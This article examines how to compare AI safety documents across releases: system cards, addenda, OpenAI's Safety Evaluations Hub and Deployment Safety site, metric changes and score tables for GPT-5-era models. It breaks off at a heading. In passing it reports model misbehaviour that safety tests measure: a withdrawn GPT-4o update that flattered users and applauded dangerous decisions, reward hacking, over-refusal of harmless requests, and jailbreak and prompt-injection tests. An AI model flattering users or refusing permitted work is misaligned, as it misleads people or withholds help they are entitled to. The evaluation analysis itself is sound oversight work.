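# How living results pages, addenda and renamed models affect the comparison of AI safety documents over time

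## What comparing two model releases from their documents requires

A system card is the document that an AI developer publishes with a new model to report its safety tests, the risks it found and the safeguards it added. The developer writes the card, though some cards include findings from outside testers. Google and some others use the older term "model card", which comes from *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). That paper proposed standard documents to accompany machine-learning models, partly because their general use would let people choosing a model "compare and contrast different models in a well-informed way".

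The cards have since grown long. OpenAI's joint card for its o3 and o4-mini models runs to 31.5 pages, 16 of them on frontier risks, meaning the ways a very capable model could contribute to severe harm, according to *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), part of the non-profit Future of Life Institute's grading of AI companies. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 covers tests before release, answers to requests that break its usage policy, "reward hacking" (gaming a task's scoring instead of doing the task), the safety of the models as coding and computer-use agents, their alignment, and their welfare. In *Blueprints of Trust*, Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025) list system cards at OpenAI and Anthropic, model cards at Google and "Transparency Notes" at Microsoft, and expect the lack of a common format to confuse anyone comparing products.

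Outsiders compare successive cards mainly to find out whether safety improved from one release to the next, and whether the developer dropped or altered a test. These questions need separate answers because a total score can stay the same while individual items change. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) tracks what developers disclose about pretraining, the first stage of training, from one release to the next. Across 24 such comparisons, it records 28 items gained and 38 lost. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, two generations of an openly released model family, both scored 17 out of 24, although OLMo 3 gained three items and lost three. In the paper, a loss means that the newer documents no longer meet a requirement that the older ones met, which does not prove that the developer withdrew anything or changed its practice.

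Two releases are easiest to compare when each has one unchanging card. Since 2025, three other forms of documentation have complicated the comparison. One is the living page, a web page of results that the developer keeps editing at the same address. OpenAI opened one, the Safety Evaluations Hub, in May 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* quotes OpenAI's explanation that cards give safety metrics at launch, while the Hub would share them "on an ongoing basis".

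An addendum is a shorter document that covers a later version or variant of a model and relies on an earlier card for methods and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card Addendum*, for GPT-5.1, gives updated baseline scores and refers readers to the GPT-5 card for the safeguards, which it describes as largely the same.

Model names can also change or be reused. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), subtitled "August Updates", covers models called GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna. Different models with the same two names, released in July, kept running in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and OpenAI distinguishes the two pairs by month.

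### The conditions for a valid comparison

A safety score depends on the model, the prompts, who or what judges the answers, the rule that turns judgements into a number, and how the developer ran the model. A difference between two scores reflects the models alone only if the other factors stayed the same.

Identifying the model is difficult because one product name can cover several dated versions. Each dated version is one exact set of weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and carries a date or version number. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, for example, compares the 15 August version of ChatGPT's default model, known as GPT-5 Instant, with the update OpenAI launched on 3 October. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of whether people have become stricter judges of chatbots, accepts as "frozen" only dated vendor snapshots and models with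 fixed, downloadable weights. It excludes aliases, which are names that a vendor can point at a newer model at any time. Even a frozen model can behave differently in use, since a vendor may change the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), the length limit on answers, or the settings that govern how the model picks its words.

The grader is usually another language model that checks each answer against a written policy, so a new grader or a reworded policy can change the score on identical answers. A change of metric can also change it. On its content tests, OpenAI reports not_unsafe, the share of answers that do not break its content policy. On HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) adjusts the metric for length, because longer answers have more chances to collect points. Scores now lose 2.99 points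 for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, and shorter answers gain correspondingly. On the same answers, GPT-5.2 Instant leads GPT-5.5 Instant by 51.5 to 50.9 before the adjustment, and GPT-5.5 Instant leads by 51.4 to 50.6 after it.

Category labels and test settings also need checking. In that card, OpenAI renamed its "violence" category "gore" without changing the test, and merged "harassment" into "hate". A reader who matched rows by name would miss that "gore" continues the "violence" series, and would treat "hate" as the same category even though it now includes harassment. As for settings, in August 2026 OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning effort it deploys, which is the setting most users get, and its capability tests at the highest.

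Developers seldom publish all of this. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 102,000 reported results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one of the few details needed to rerun the test. The temperature setting, which controls how random a model's answers are, was missing from 93.9%. For the 180 pairs of model and benchmark reported by both the developer and an outsider, the outsiders filled in 16.6% of the basic fields on average and the developers none. These figures measure reporting, and a developer may have run a careful test and described it badly, but a badly described test makes scores almost as hard to compare as a careless one.

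The comparison also needs a statement of uncertainty, because the size of a gap doesn't reliably show whether it is real. In the May 2026 card, GPT-5.5 Instant scores 0.827 on hate, against 0.904 for GPT-5.3 Instant, and 0.806 on sexual content, against 0.857. OpenAI marks only the smaller fall, on sexual content, as statistically significant. It used an exact McNemar test, which compares both models on the same prompts and counts only those where one passes and the other fails. If the models were equally safe, these disagreements should split about evenly. OpenAI does not list the number of prompts per category beside the scores, but a smaller hate set would explain the result.

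Finally, the comparison needs a fixed copy of each document that anyone can cite and open later. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023), which scored ten developers on 100 points of disclosure, linked its evidence to copies on archive.org instead of the companies' live pages, so that later edits would not change the evidence.

### A score difference taken apart

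In an example with invented numbers, a developer's card reports that its model scored 0.92 on a content-safety test where higher is better. A year later, the successor's card reports 0.85 under the same test name, an apparent fall of 0.07. In the meantime, the developer replaced many of the test's prompts and updated the old model without announcing it.

| Model | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
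| Old model, launch version | 0.92 (in the old card) | 0.78 (unpublished) |
| Old model, latest version | not run | 0.80 (in the new card) |
| New model | not run | 0.85 (in the new card) |

The fall splits into three steps:

0.85 − 0.92 = (0.78 − 0.92) + (0.80 − 0.78) + (0.85 − 0.80) = −0.14 + 0.02 + 0.05 = −0.07

The −0.14 is a test change, meaning any change to the prompts, grader, policy, metric or settings that alters the score of an unchanged model. The +0.02 comes from the unannounced update. Only the +0.05 is a difference between the new model and the one it replaces, and it is an improvement. On the new test, the new model is 0.07 better than the old model as launched, although it had seemed 0.07 worse.

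The 0.80 is a re-run baseline, the earlier model's score when it was tested again on the new test for comparison with the new model. From 0.92, 0.85 and 0.80, a reader can work out the last term, the new model's lead of 0.05, and that the other two terms add up to −0.12, but not the size of either one. The published numbers fit a test change of −0.12 with no update. They also fit a test change of −0.02 with an update of −0.10, which would mean that the model people were using had become markedly less safe since its card came out. Separating the two terms requires the launch version's score on the new test, 0.78.

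OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) warns that comparison values for live models come from their latest versions and "may vary slightly from values published at launch". The cards of May and August 2026 carry similar notes. The differences are not always slight, as GPT-5.5 Instant scores 0.703 on gore in the May card and 0.604 in the August one. The August table has separate columns for that model's May and June updates, so the plain "GPT-5.5 Instant" column probably shows the launch version, and the drop probably comes from a change in the test. This is uncertain, because OpenAI's note about latest versions appears above the same table. OpenAI also advises there that scores from previous cards that are missing from the table should generally not be considered directly comparable.

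Even with a re-run baseline, the +0.05 is a lead only on the new test, and another test might give a different lead or none. For example, the gap on hate between GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant was 0.077 in the May table and zero in the August table, where both models scored 1.000.

A difference in scores can also be due to chance. Suppose the invented new test has 200 prompts, so a 0.05 lead is a net gain of ten. If the new model passes ten prompts that the old one failed and loses none, a McNemar test gives a probability of about 0.002 that chance alone would produce a split this lopsided. If it gains thirty and loses twenty, the probability is about 0.2, and the lead may well be luck. The two cards would show the same scores in both cases.

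### Why developers replace tests

A developer may have a legitimate reason to change a test, such as saturation. A test is saturated when models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. A model that scores 0.995 can gain at most 0.005, or five prompts in a thousand, and random variation in the answers can easily hide a gain that small. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI described its standard set of disallowed requests as "relatively saturated" and no longer useful for tracking small changes, and said it would soon stop publishing the set. The replacement, Production Benchmarks, is a harder set with long, many-turn conversations that OpenAI builds from difficult examples in its production data. Saturation affects other fields of testing too, and *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studies it systematically. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*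 (2024) names saturation as a reason to raise its thresholds or add indicators, and *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which revised the indicators, includes a map from the old ones to the new.

Releases are easier to compare after a change of test if the developer runs both the old and new tests on the same models for at least one release. OpenAI did this in the GPT-5 card, which has a table for each. The overlap shows how much harder the new test is, but it doesn't reveal later changes to that test, and outsiders have little information for checking those. The programmer Simon Willison, writing about the GPT-5.1 document in *GPT-5.1 system card addendum*, complained of "vanishingly little detail" about what the new test, Production Benchmarks, covers beyond the names of its categories.

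OpenAI chose cases for the set that its existing models were not yet handling well, so a new model that is no safer overall but fails on different prompts would tend to score better than its predecessors. This effect does not always decide the result, since GPT-5.5 Instant scored below GPT-5.3 Instant in several categories in May 2026, but it means that a lead over a re-run baseline may not reflect a lead in general use.

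### What a developer would have to disclose about versions

The missing 0.78 in the invented example is easier to recover if the developer names its model versions and keeps the old ones available. Bommasani and colleagues covered naming with two indicators in 2023. The one for a versioning protocol is worded "Is there a disclosed version and versioning protocol for the model?" They define versioning as giving every instance of the model a unique identifier and guaranteeing that a fixed version number will always lead to the same unaltered model. A developer may also offer a name whose model does change, if it labels that name "latest" or "unstable".

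The other indicator is the question "Is there a disclosed change log for the model?" A change log here means a description of each change to the model, and each change should bring a new version number. The developer earns the point only if a technical reader can understand what changed. With both in place, a reader of the invented cards would at least know that the model was updated between 0.92 and 0.80, though not how much of the gap the update explains.

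Both indicators concern the model, whereas a document's changelog is a dated list of what the developer altered in the text or the scores after publication. Anthropic's Claude 4 card has one, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) has a "Change log" heading at the top of the page. A developer could satisfy both of the 2023 Index's indicators and still replace last month's scores on a web page without keeping a record of the old ones.

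## OpenAI's Safety Evaluations Hub and its later Deployment Safety site

OpenAI opened the Safety Evaluations Hub on 14 May 2025, after months of complaints about late or missing safety reports across much of the industry. Tom's Guide wrote at the time that developers often released models without a report, publishing some reports months later and never publishing others. xAI, the developer of Grok, had just missed its own deadline for a safety report, and one of Google's newer Gemini models had done worse on safety tests than its predecessors. The Financial Times reported in April that OpenAI employees worried the pace of releases left them too little time to complete tests properly. Wiggers (2025) wrote in *OpenAI pledges to publish AI safety test results more often* that the company had also angered some ethicists by not publishing technical reports for certain models.

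The Hub also followed a faulty update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 25 April and withdrew it within days, after users posted screenshots of the chatbot applauding dangerous decisions. 이 (2025), in *Safety evaluations hub*, a set of slides for a seminar at Seoul National University, summarised a Korean newspaper's view that the Hub's official purpose was transparency but its real purpose was to answer the controversy. Outsiders can compare the Hub with what OpenAI promised, though they can't verify the company's motive.

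In *Safety evaluations hub* (2025), the text of which is copied on an unofficial mirror, OpenAI promises to update the Hub "periodically". Wiggers reports a slightly firmer promise to update it alongside "major model updates", and that OpenAI may add tests over time. Neither version commits OpenAI to an interval, and the company can decide which model updates count as "major".

OpenAI called the Hub's results a "subset" of its safety tests, meant only as a "snapshot". It told readers to consider them alongside its system cards, its research releases and its assessments under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for testing whether a model could contribute to severe harm. The Hub covered only text conversations, and its four families of tests left out flattery, the fault that had just forced OpenAI to withdraw a model. OpenAI reported a flattery score in the GPT-5 system card in August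 2025.

### The four families of tests

Visitors to the Hub chose a test and compared several OpenAI models on it. The ranges below come from eWEEK's *How OpenAI Says Its New Safety Hub is ‘Making AI Models More Secure’* (2025), published five days after the Hub launched.

| Family | Test or metric | Scores across models, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Disallowed content | not_unsafe (higher is better) | about 0.99 for most models |
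| Disallowed content | not_overrefuse (higher is better) | 0.65 to 0.80 |
| Jailbreaks | StrongReject (higher is better) | 0.23 to 0.85 |
| Jailbreaks | Human-sourced attacks (higher is better) | 0.90 to 1.00 |
| Hallucinations | SimpleQA, accuracy (higher is better) | 0.09 to 0.59 |
| Hallucinations | SimpleQA, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 0.41 to 0.86 |
| Hallucinations | PersonQA, accuracy (higher is better) | 0.17 to 0.70 |
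| Hallucinations | PersonQA, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 0.13 to 0.52 |
| Instruction hierarchy | System against user message (higher is better) | 0.50 to 0.85 |
| Instruction hierarchy | Developer against user message (higher is better) | 0.15 to 0.77 |
| Instruction hierarchy | System against developer message (higher is better) | 0.55 to 0.93 |

For disallowed content, an automatic grader checked answers to requests that break OpenAI's policies, such as requests for hateful material or illicit advice. OpenAI used a standard set of prompts and a harder "challenge" set. The metric not_overrefuse is the share of harmless requests that the model complies with. It has to be reported with not_unsafe because a model that refused everything would score 1.0 on not_unsafe and 0 on not_overrefuse. In OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card*, from February 2025, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 both scored 0.99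 on not_unsafe for prompts that combine text and images, but GPT-4o accepted 48% of the harmless requests and GPT-4.5 only 31%. On the Hub, too, the models all scored near the maximum on not_unsafe and differed more on not_overrefuse, where o3-mini scored highest at 0.80.

StrongReject is an academic benchmark that tests a model against common jailbreaks (prompts written to get round its safety training) from the research literature. On the Hub, OpenAI scored it with goodness@0.1, which measures the model's safety against the most effective 10% of attack techniques for each prompt. In a hypothetical test of 20 techniques per prompt, where each answer is either safe or unsafe, goodness@0.1 counts only the two most effective techniques. If exactly two techniques succeed on every prompt, the average share of safe answers is 0.90 but goodness@0.1 is 0. If only one succeeds on each prompt, the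 average is 0.95 and goodness@0.1 is 0.5.

OpenAI has published StrongReject scores using two different metrics. Its card for o3 and o4-mini used not_unsafe and reported 0.97 for o3, 0.96 for o4-mini and 0.97 for o1. The GPT-5 card also used not_unsafe, and described inserting known jailbreaks into examples from OpenAI's own refusal tests. In that card, GPT-4o scored between 0.937 and 0.981, depending on the type of harm. On the Hub, which used the other metric, no model had scored above 0.85, including GPT-4o. A reader comparing the StrongReject scores on the Hub with those in the GPT-5 card would therefore see a large improvement in GPT-4o, most of which probably comes from the change of metric.

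The same problem affects a comparison within the Hub. eWEEK concluded that the models were robust against manual attacks but susceptible to automated ones. It based this on their high scores on human-sourced attacks, which are prompts OpenAI collected from red teamers, and their low scores on StrongReject. The conclusion may be true, but OpenAI's text mentions goodness@0.1, a near-worst-case measure, only for StrongReject. If the human-sourced score is an average over all the attacks, as it is in the o3 card, the gap between the two scores is weak evidence of which kind of attack is more dangerous.

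The Hub's hallucination tests are SimpleQA, a set of 4,000 factual questions with short answers, and PersonQA, which covers publicly available facts about people. Accuracy and the hallucination rate need not add up to 100%, because a model can decline to answer, so models with similar accuracy can have different hallucination rates. In the GPT-5 card, gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% of SimpleQA correctly and o4-mini 24%, but gpt-5-thinking-mini hallucinated on 26% of the questions and o4-mini on 75%. OpenAI ran the Hub's versions without web browsing, which ChatGPT has on by default, so the Hub's hallucination rates may overstate how often ChatGPT users see a false answer.

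The fourth family concerns conflicting instructions. OpenAI trains its models to put system messages first, then messages from the developer who builds a product on the model, then messages from the user. A model passes if it follows the instruction with the highest priority. The lowest score in this family was 0.15, from a model that followed the developer over the user in only 15% of conflicts between them. This result would have mattered to a company that had built a product on that model and relied on its instructions to restrain users.

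The Hub also identified some models by date. eWEEK's report lists two dated versions of GPT-4o, from May and August 2024, alongside undated names such as GPT-4 Turbo. Readers can therefore tell which GPT-4o OpenAI tested, whereas the GPT-5 card compares the new models only with "GPT-4o", without a date. But both dated versions are older than the April 2025 update that OpenAI withdrew, so their scores do not measure that update's safety.

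### What changed on the page after the launch

OpenAI probably edited the page after launch day and left the date alone. The mirrored copy still has the line "Last updated: May 14, 2025", which was launch day. Tom's Guide and *OpenAI introduces safety evaluations hub for AI model performance tracking* (2025), a launch-day report on Investing.com, both call the first family "Harmful content". The mirrored copy calls it "Disallowed content", and the definition has changed to match. This isn't proof, because the mirror isn't OpenAI's own site and whoever runs it could have altered the text.

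An independent tutorial from early 2026, also called *OpenAI Safety Evaluations Hub*, summarises the page and includes several details missing from the launch reports. The disallowed-content tests now include Production Benchmarks, and SimpleQA appears in a variant named "simpleqa-verified". In one of the instruction tests, a user tries to trick a maths tutor into giving away the solution. In others, the model must not output a certain phrase or password.

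OpenAI must have added Production Benchmarks to the Hub later, because it introduced the set with ChatGPT agent in July 2025. If the tutorial is accurate, OpenAI added the set between that month and early 2026, though no source gives the exact date.

The date of the SimpleQA change is less certain still. OpenAI still used the plain name "SimpleQA" in the GPT-5 card in August 2025, which hints at a later switch. "Verified" suggests that someone checked the questions and perhaps removed faulty ones, yet the tutorial lists 4,000 questions for the variant, the same number as in the original. Either the number stayed the same or the description is out of date. If the questions did change, SimpleQA scores from May 2025 and early 2026 come from different tests.

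The tutor and password tests may have been on the Hub from the first day. Their absence from the launch coverage is weak evidence that they came later, because visitors could select which tests to look at and eWEEK reported only the three kinds of conflict.

OpenAI may also have removed the not_overrefuse metric from the Hub. The tutorial treats not_unsafe as the key metric for disallowed content and omits not_overrefuse, although the tutorial may simply be incomplete. OpenAI also reported only not_unsafe for disallowed content in the GPT-5 card, even though that card introduced a new training method meant to make models more helpful on ambiguous requests. If OpenAI did remove not_overrefuse from the Hub, readers lost the disallowed-content metric on which the models had differed most at launch.

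The standard set, by contrast, seems to have remained available despite OpenAI's plan to stop publishing it. According to the tutorial, it was still on the Hub months after the GPT-5 card came out, next to Production Benchmarks. Having both sets there helped anyone comparing models, provided that OpenAI ran the same models on both.

OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025), a two-page overview, lists the Hub next to system cards under "Transparency" and links to it. The overview dates from October 2025, the last certain date for the Hub. Later evidence of the Hub's contents is second-hand.

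### The Deployment Safety site

By May 2026 OpenAI was directing readers of its general safety page to the deployment safety hub, a different site from the Safety Evaluations Hub. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' policy pages, saved the page on 24 and 28 May. Both versions include the line "Explore the deployment safety hub", and neither mentions the Safety Evaluations Hub.

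Deployment Safety is a library of documents. According to its front page, OpenAI's *Deployment safety*, the site's purpose is to share the company's technical safety work, "including how deployed models perform in evaluations". The page lists system cards, addenda and updates, each with its own address. In late November 2026, four of the eight entries were addenda or updates, including an addendum to the GPT-6 Luna card for an update of 29 October. On this site, OpenAI publishes new results for an existing model in a separate document and leaves the older one in place.

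The Deployment Safety site's opening date is hard to establish. The saved safety page proves that the site existed by 24 May 2026. It probably opened earlier, because it holds OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), which is dated 3 March. But a document's date doesn't show when OpenAI added it to the site, which also holds the GPT-5 card under its original date of 7 August 2025, when OpenAI was still promoting the Hub. The March card also links to the GPT-5.2 document at its old address on the main website.

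The new site has no table of many models like the Hub's, and its documents do not always cover the Hub's four families of tests. The GPT-5.3 Instant card includes Production Benchmarks for disallowed content; simulated conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm; and HealthBench. It has no StrongReject, SimpleQA, PersonQA or instruction-hierarchy scores. Someone who wanted to know whether GPT-5.3 Instant was easier to jailbreak than GPT-5.2 Instant would have to look outside the card, most naturally at the Hub, if OpenAI was still updating it.

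No known statement by OpenAI establishes whether it closed the Safety Evaluations Hub, redirected its address or just stopped linking to it. The front page of Deployment Safety does not mention the Hub. By late November 2026, the parent address of the Hub's page on OpenAI's website led to a list of 59 items titled *Research and releases*, and the Hub was not among the newest entries. OpenAI has not described Deployment Safety as the Hub's replacement, although the two overlap in purpose.

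Older documents can take some effort to find even on the new site. In September 2026 ConductAtlas noticed that OpenAI had removed several system cards from the visible list on its general safety page and added a "Load more" button. The change did not necessarily affect the documents themselves, but visitors who did not press the button would have seen a shorter list.

### What readers gained and lost

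The Hub's main advantage was that readers could compare models several generations apart on the same test. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI compares each main model with one predecessor, and in the GPT-5.3 Instant card with two. To compare more distant generations, a reader has to combine results from several cards, and each step may involve a different test or an unannounced update. Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* mentions GPT-4.1 among the models on the Hub at launch. OpenAI's general safety page in May 2026 listed cards going back to early 2025 but had no entry for GPT-4.1, so the Hub may have been the main public source of OpenAI's safety scores for that model.

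The other advantage was that the Hub could report results after launch. OpenAI changes models that are already in use, as it had just done with GPT-4o, and a page it could edit at any time suited this better than a document from launch day. But the mirror and the tutorial contain no scores, so they don't show whether OpenAI ever posted a new result for a model already on the Hub.

Despite these gains, the page does not preserve its earlier versions. OpenAI said it revised its tests because they had become saturated, and the launch scores of about 0.99 on disallowed content support this. Saturation is a good reason to add tests and even to retire old ones, but it doesn't explain why the page has only one "last updated" date and no changelog or archive of old tables.

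GPT-5.3 Instant scored 0.868 on hate in its own card in March 2026, then 0.904 in May and 1.000 in August. Because separate documents preserve the three scores, a reader can ask how much of the rise comes from changes to the test. If OpenAI had kept one page and overwritten it each time, only the 1.000 would remain, and the model would appear to have always had a perfect score in that category.

A fixed card also lets outsiders check the developer's summary against the numbers in the card. OpenAI wrote in March that GPT-5.3 Instant did better on average than GPT-5.1 Instant and worse than GPT-5.2 Instant on disallowed content. A plain average of the eight categories in the table gives 0.909 for GPT-5.1 Instant, 0.916 for GPT-5.2 Instant and 0.905 for GPT-5.3 Instant, which puts the newest model last. OpenAI may have weighted the categories by their number of prompts, or included tests that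 aren't in the table. The differences are also small and may be noise. Still, anyone can use the card's figures to raise the discrepancy with OpenAI, and will be able to do so in five years if OpenAI leaves the card unchanged or someone keeps a copy.

The public record of the Hub's launch scores is already less detailed. eWEEK's article gives the ranges of scores but mostly doesn't name the models that received them. A reader who has only the article can learn that an OpenAI model scored 0.23 on StrongReject in May 2025, but not which one, and so can't tell whether its successor improved.

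Engadget raised a broader objection when the Hub opened: OpenAI runs the tests and chooses what to publish, so nobody can be sure that it shares all its problems. The same is true of system cards, and OpenAI did publish unflattering numbers on the Hub, including scores for hallucinations and conflicting instructions. But the objection is stronger for a page that OpenAI can edit without leaving a record. Critics can hold the company to what it chose to publish in a card, whereas it could change what the Hub showed at any time. Without an old copy, a reader couldn't tell whether OpenAI had removed a test because its models were doing badly or because every model passed.

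## The addenda from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2

While the Hub was still open, OpenAI also published a separate document each time it updated its main models. Five of these documents form a series: the GPT-5 system card (7 August 2025), an addendum on sensitive conversations (27 October), an addendum for GPT-5.1 (12 November), an "update" for GPT-5.2 (11 December) and an addendum for GPT-5.2-Codex (18 December). Several models appear in two documents, so a reader can check whether a model's score changed between them.

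### The five documents

OpenAI launched GPT-5 as a system of models under one name. A fast model answers most questions, a slower one reasons at length about harder ones, and a router chooses between them. In the August card, OpenAI calls the two models gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking. From October it calls the fast one "Instant".

| Document | Length | Models compared on content tests | Left to earlier documents |
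|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 card, 7 August | about 125,000 characters on the web | gpt-5-main with GPT-4o; gpt-5-thinking with o3 | – |
| Sensitive conversations, 27 October | 3 pages | GPT-5 Instant of 15 August with GPT-5 Instant of 3 October | details of hallucination tests |
| GPT-5.1, 12 November | 4 pages | GPT-5.1 Instant with both versions of GPT-5 Instant; GPT-5.1 Thinking with GPT-5 Thinking | safeguards; method of the severe-harm assessment |
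| GPT-5.2, 11 December | 26 pages | both GPT-5.2 models with both GPT-5.1 models | most safeguards |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, 18 December | 21 pages | GPT-5.2-Codex with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | most safeguards; why chat tests matter less for this model |

The October addendum covers disallowed content, jailbreaks, image inputs and SimpleQA, but does not assess severe harm. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) drops SimpleQA, keeps the other three and covers severe harm in one paragraph without scores. GPT-5.1 stayed in the "High" category for biological and chemical risk, and OpenAI ruled out that level for cybersecurity and AI self-improvement based on tests of "near-final checkpoints" (snapshots from late in training).

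OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), for GPT-5.2, is closer to a full card. About 15 of its 26 pages concern severe harm, and it also has sections on prompt injection (hidden instructions in material the model reads), hallucination, health, deception, cybersecurity requests, languages and bias. It leaves out the August card's SimpleQA, flattery and conflicting-instruction tests.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) covers a version of GPT-5.2 built for programming. The best baseline for it is OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), published a month earlier, which includes image tests, a test of whether the model refuses to write malware, and a prompt-injection test. The December addendum has none of these, though its introduction still has a sentence, also found in the November card, saying that the document will detail the training against prompt injection.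 Codex-Max had scored 1 on both the malware and prompt-injection tests, so OpenAI may have dropped them because scores could not improve further, but it doesn't give a reason.

All five documents report content scores on Production Benchmarks, which covers several languages. OpenAI cautions that the error rates do not represent average use. The benchmark had 13 categories in October and November, 11 in the GPT-5.2 update and 12 in the Codex addendum a week later.

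### What the October addendum recorded

On 3 October OpenAI changed the model that most ChatGPT users were talking to, after working with more than 170 mental health experts to improve how the model responds to people in distress. On 27 October OpenAI published scores for the model before and after the change, so readers can compare two dated versions of a product that kept the same name.

The addendum also introduced two tests, one for users who show signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, and one for unhealthy emotional attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI also ran both on the older August version. The share of acceptable answers rose from 0.273 to 0.926 on mental health and from 0.507 to 0.976 on emotional reliance. Some of the gain probably comes from OpenAI choosing test cases that its existing models, including the August version, handled badly. But this selection is unlikely to account for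 the whole 0.65 rise on mental health.

The addendum also lets readers check whether the model improved in two areas OpenAI had promised to target. In August OpenAI admitted that gpt-5-main did significantly worse than GPT-4o on threatening hate and on exploitative sexual content. Between the August and October versions, the score on sexual content rose from 0.785 to 0.910, while the score on threatening hate rose only from 0.780 to 0.791.

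With the October update, accuracy on SimpleQA fell from 0.46 to 0.44 and the hallucination rate rose from 0.49 to 0.52. OpenAI published both figures without comment. With 4,000 questions, chance alone would seldom produce a gap of 0.03, though it could more easily produce one of 0.02. In the August card, GPT-4o had also scored 0.44 and 0.52, while gpt-5-main had scored 0.46 and 0.47. The October update therefore seems to have cancelled the small lead that GPT-5's fast model had over its predecessor on this test. OpenAI left SimpleQA out of the later documents in the chain, so it is unknown whether GPT-5.1 regained that lead.

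The GPT-4o update of April 2025 also changed a live default model, but there is much less public information about it. The August card covers the rollback in one sentence. It gives flattery scores (lower is better) of 0.145 for the "most recent" GPT-4o, 0.052 for gpt-5-main and 0.040 for gpt-5-thinking, but none for the version that OpenAI withdrew. Readers therefore can't tell how that version compared with the others or whether this test would have detected the problem. None of the four later documents includes the flattery test, even though the October update changed how the model talks to vulnerable people.

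### The note on "latest versions"

OpenAI twice repeats the GPT-5 card's note in the GPT-5.2 update, saying that scores for earlier models come from their latest versions, and adds that the tests are "subject to some variation". The note therefore allows for two causes of a changed score. OpenAI may have updated the old model, or a second run of the same model may have produced different answers or grades. The note does not mention a third possibility, that OpenAI changed the test.

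The October and November addenda have no such note. It is less necessary there because they identify the versions of GPT-5 Instant by date, so a model update can't explain why a dated version scores differently in two documents. The GPT-5.2-Codex addendum has no note either, although its main baseline, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, has no date.

### The same models in successive documents

The table below covers three models that OpenAI tested in two successive documents. A dash means that the document has no category of that name, except for "illicit, non-violent", which OpenAI shortened to "illicit" in December.

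| Test (higher is better) | GPT-5 Instant (3 Oct), October | GPT-5 Instant (3 Oct), November | GPT-5.1 Instant, November | GPT-5.1 Instant, December | GPT-5.1 Thinking, November | GPT-5.1 Thinking, December |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 0.908 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Sexual content, minors | 0.959 | 0.961 | 0.957 | 0.957 | 0.901 | 0.935 |
| Extremism | 0.925 | 0.978 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
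| Illicit, non-violent | 0.800 | 0.807 | 0.853 | 0.853 | 0.860 | 0.856 |
| Illicit, violent | 0.834 | 0.862 | 0.918 | – | 0.934 | – |
| Mental health | 0.926 | 0.944 | 0.883 | 0.883 | 0.684 | 0.684 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.976 | 0.986 | 0.945 | 0.945 | 0.785 | 0.785 |
| Self-harm, intent | 0.933 | 0.893 | 0.909 | – | 0.958 | – |
| Self-harm, instructions | 0.890 | 0.943 | 0.950 | – | 0.950 | – |
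| Harassment | – | 0.745 | 0.836 | 0.836 | 0.747 | 0.749 |
| Hate | – | 0.806 | 0.897 | 0.897 | 0.839 | 0.824 |
| Sexual content | – | 0.951 | 0.917 | 0.917 | 0.895 | 0.927 |
| Violence | – | 0.953 | 0.938 | 0.938 | 0.930 | 0.930 |
| StrongReject | 0.957 to 0.981 (four scores) | 0.850 | 0.976 | 0.976 | 0.967 | 0.959 |

GPT-5.1 Instant's scores in the November and December documents match to three decimal places in all ten content categories that appear in both, on StrongReject, and on all six image-input scores. Language models' answers usually vary from run to run, so a fresh test would be unlikely to give 17 identical results. OpenAI most likely reused the November figures, which is reasonable if neither the model nor the test had changed.

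Of the ten content scores that carried over to GPT-5.1 Thinking, four are unchanged and six changed by between 0.002 and 0.069. All six image scores are also unchanged. A model update would probably have changed all the scores. The pattern fits better with OpenAI having re-run or regraded some categories and copied the rest, but the documents don't confirm either explanation.

Two documents published 16 days apart give different scores for the October version of GPT-5 Instant in all nine categories that kept their names. Eight scores rose and one fell. OpenAI labels the version by date in both documents, so the differences must come from the test, the grader or ordinary variation between runs.

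A change in the test almost certainly caused the rise in personal data scores. The October version rose by 0.092, from 0.908 to 1.000, and the August version rose by 0.090 over the same interval, from 0.876 to 0.966. GPT-5 Thinking rose by 0.089, from 0.877 in OpenAI's September addendum for GPT-5-Codex to 0.966 in November. Three models are very unlikely to have improved by almost the same amount on one category by chance. The later scores also suggest that the set had become small. The smallest set that can produce both 0.931 and 0.966 has 29 prompts, where two failures give the first score and one gives the second. No set of 29 can produce the October scores of 0.876 and 0.908. If the set does have 29 prompts, GPT-5.1 Thinking's fall from 1.000 to 0.931 in December is a difference of two answers.

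The two new tests were not stable either, and OpenAI had warned in October that they might change. The emotional reliance score of the August version of GPT-5 Instant rose from 0.507 to 0.688 by mid-November, so the October update's gain on that test shrank from 0.469 to 0.298. The gain on mental health stayed similar, at 0.653 in the October document and 0.693 in the November one.

#### The jailbreak test

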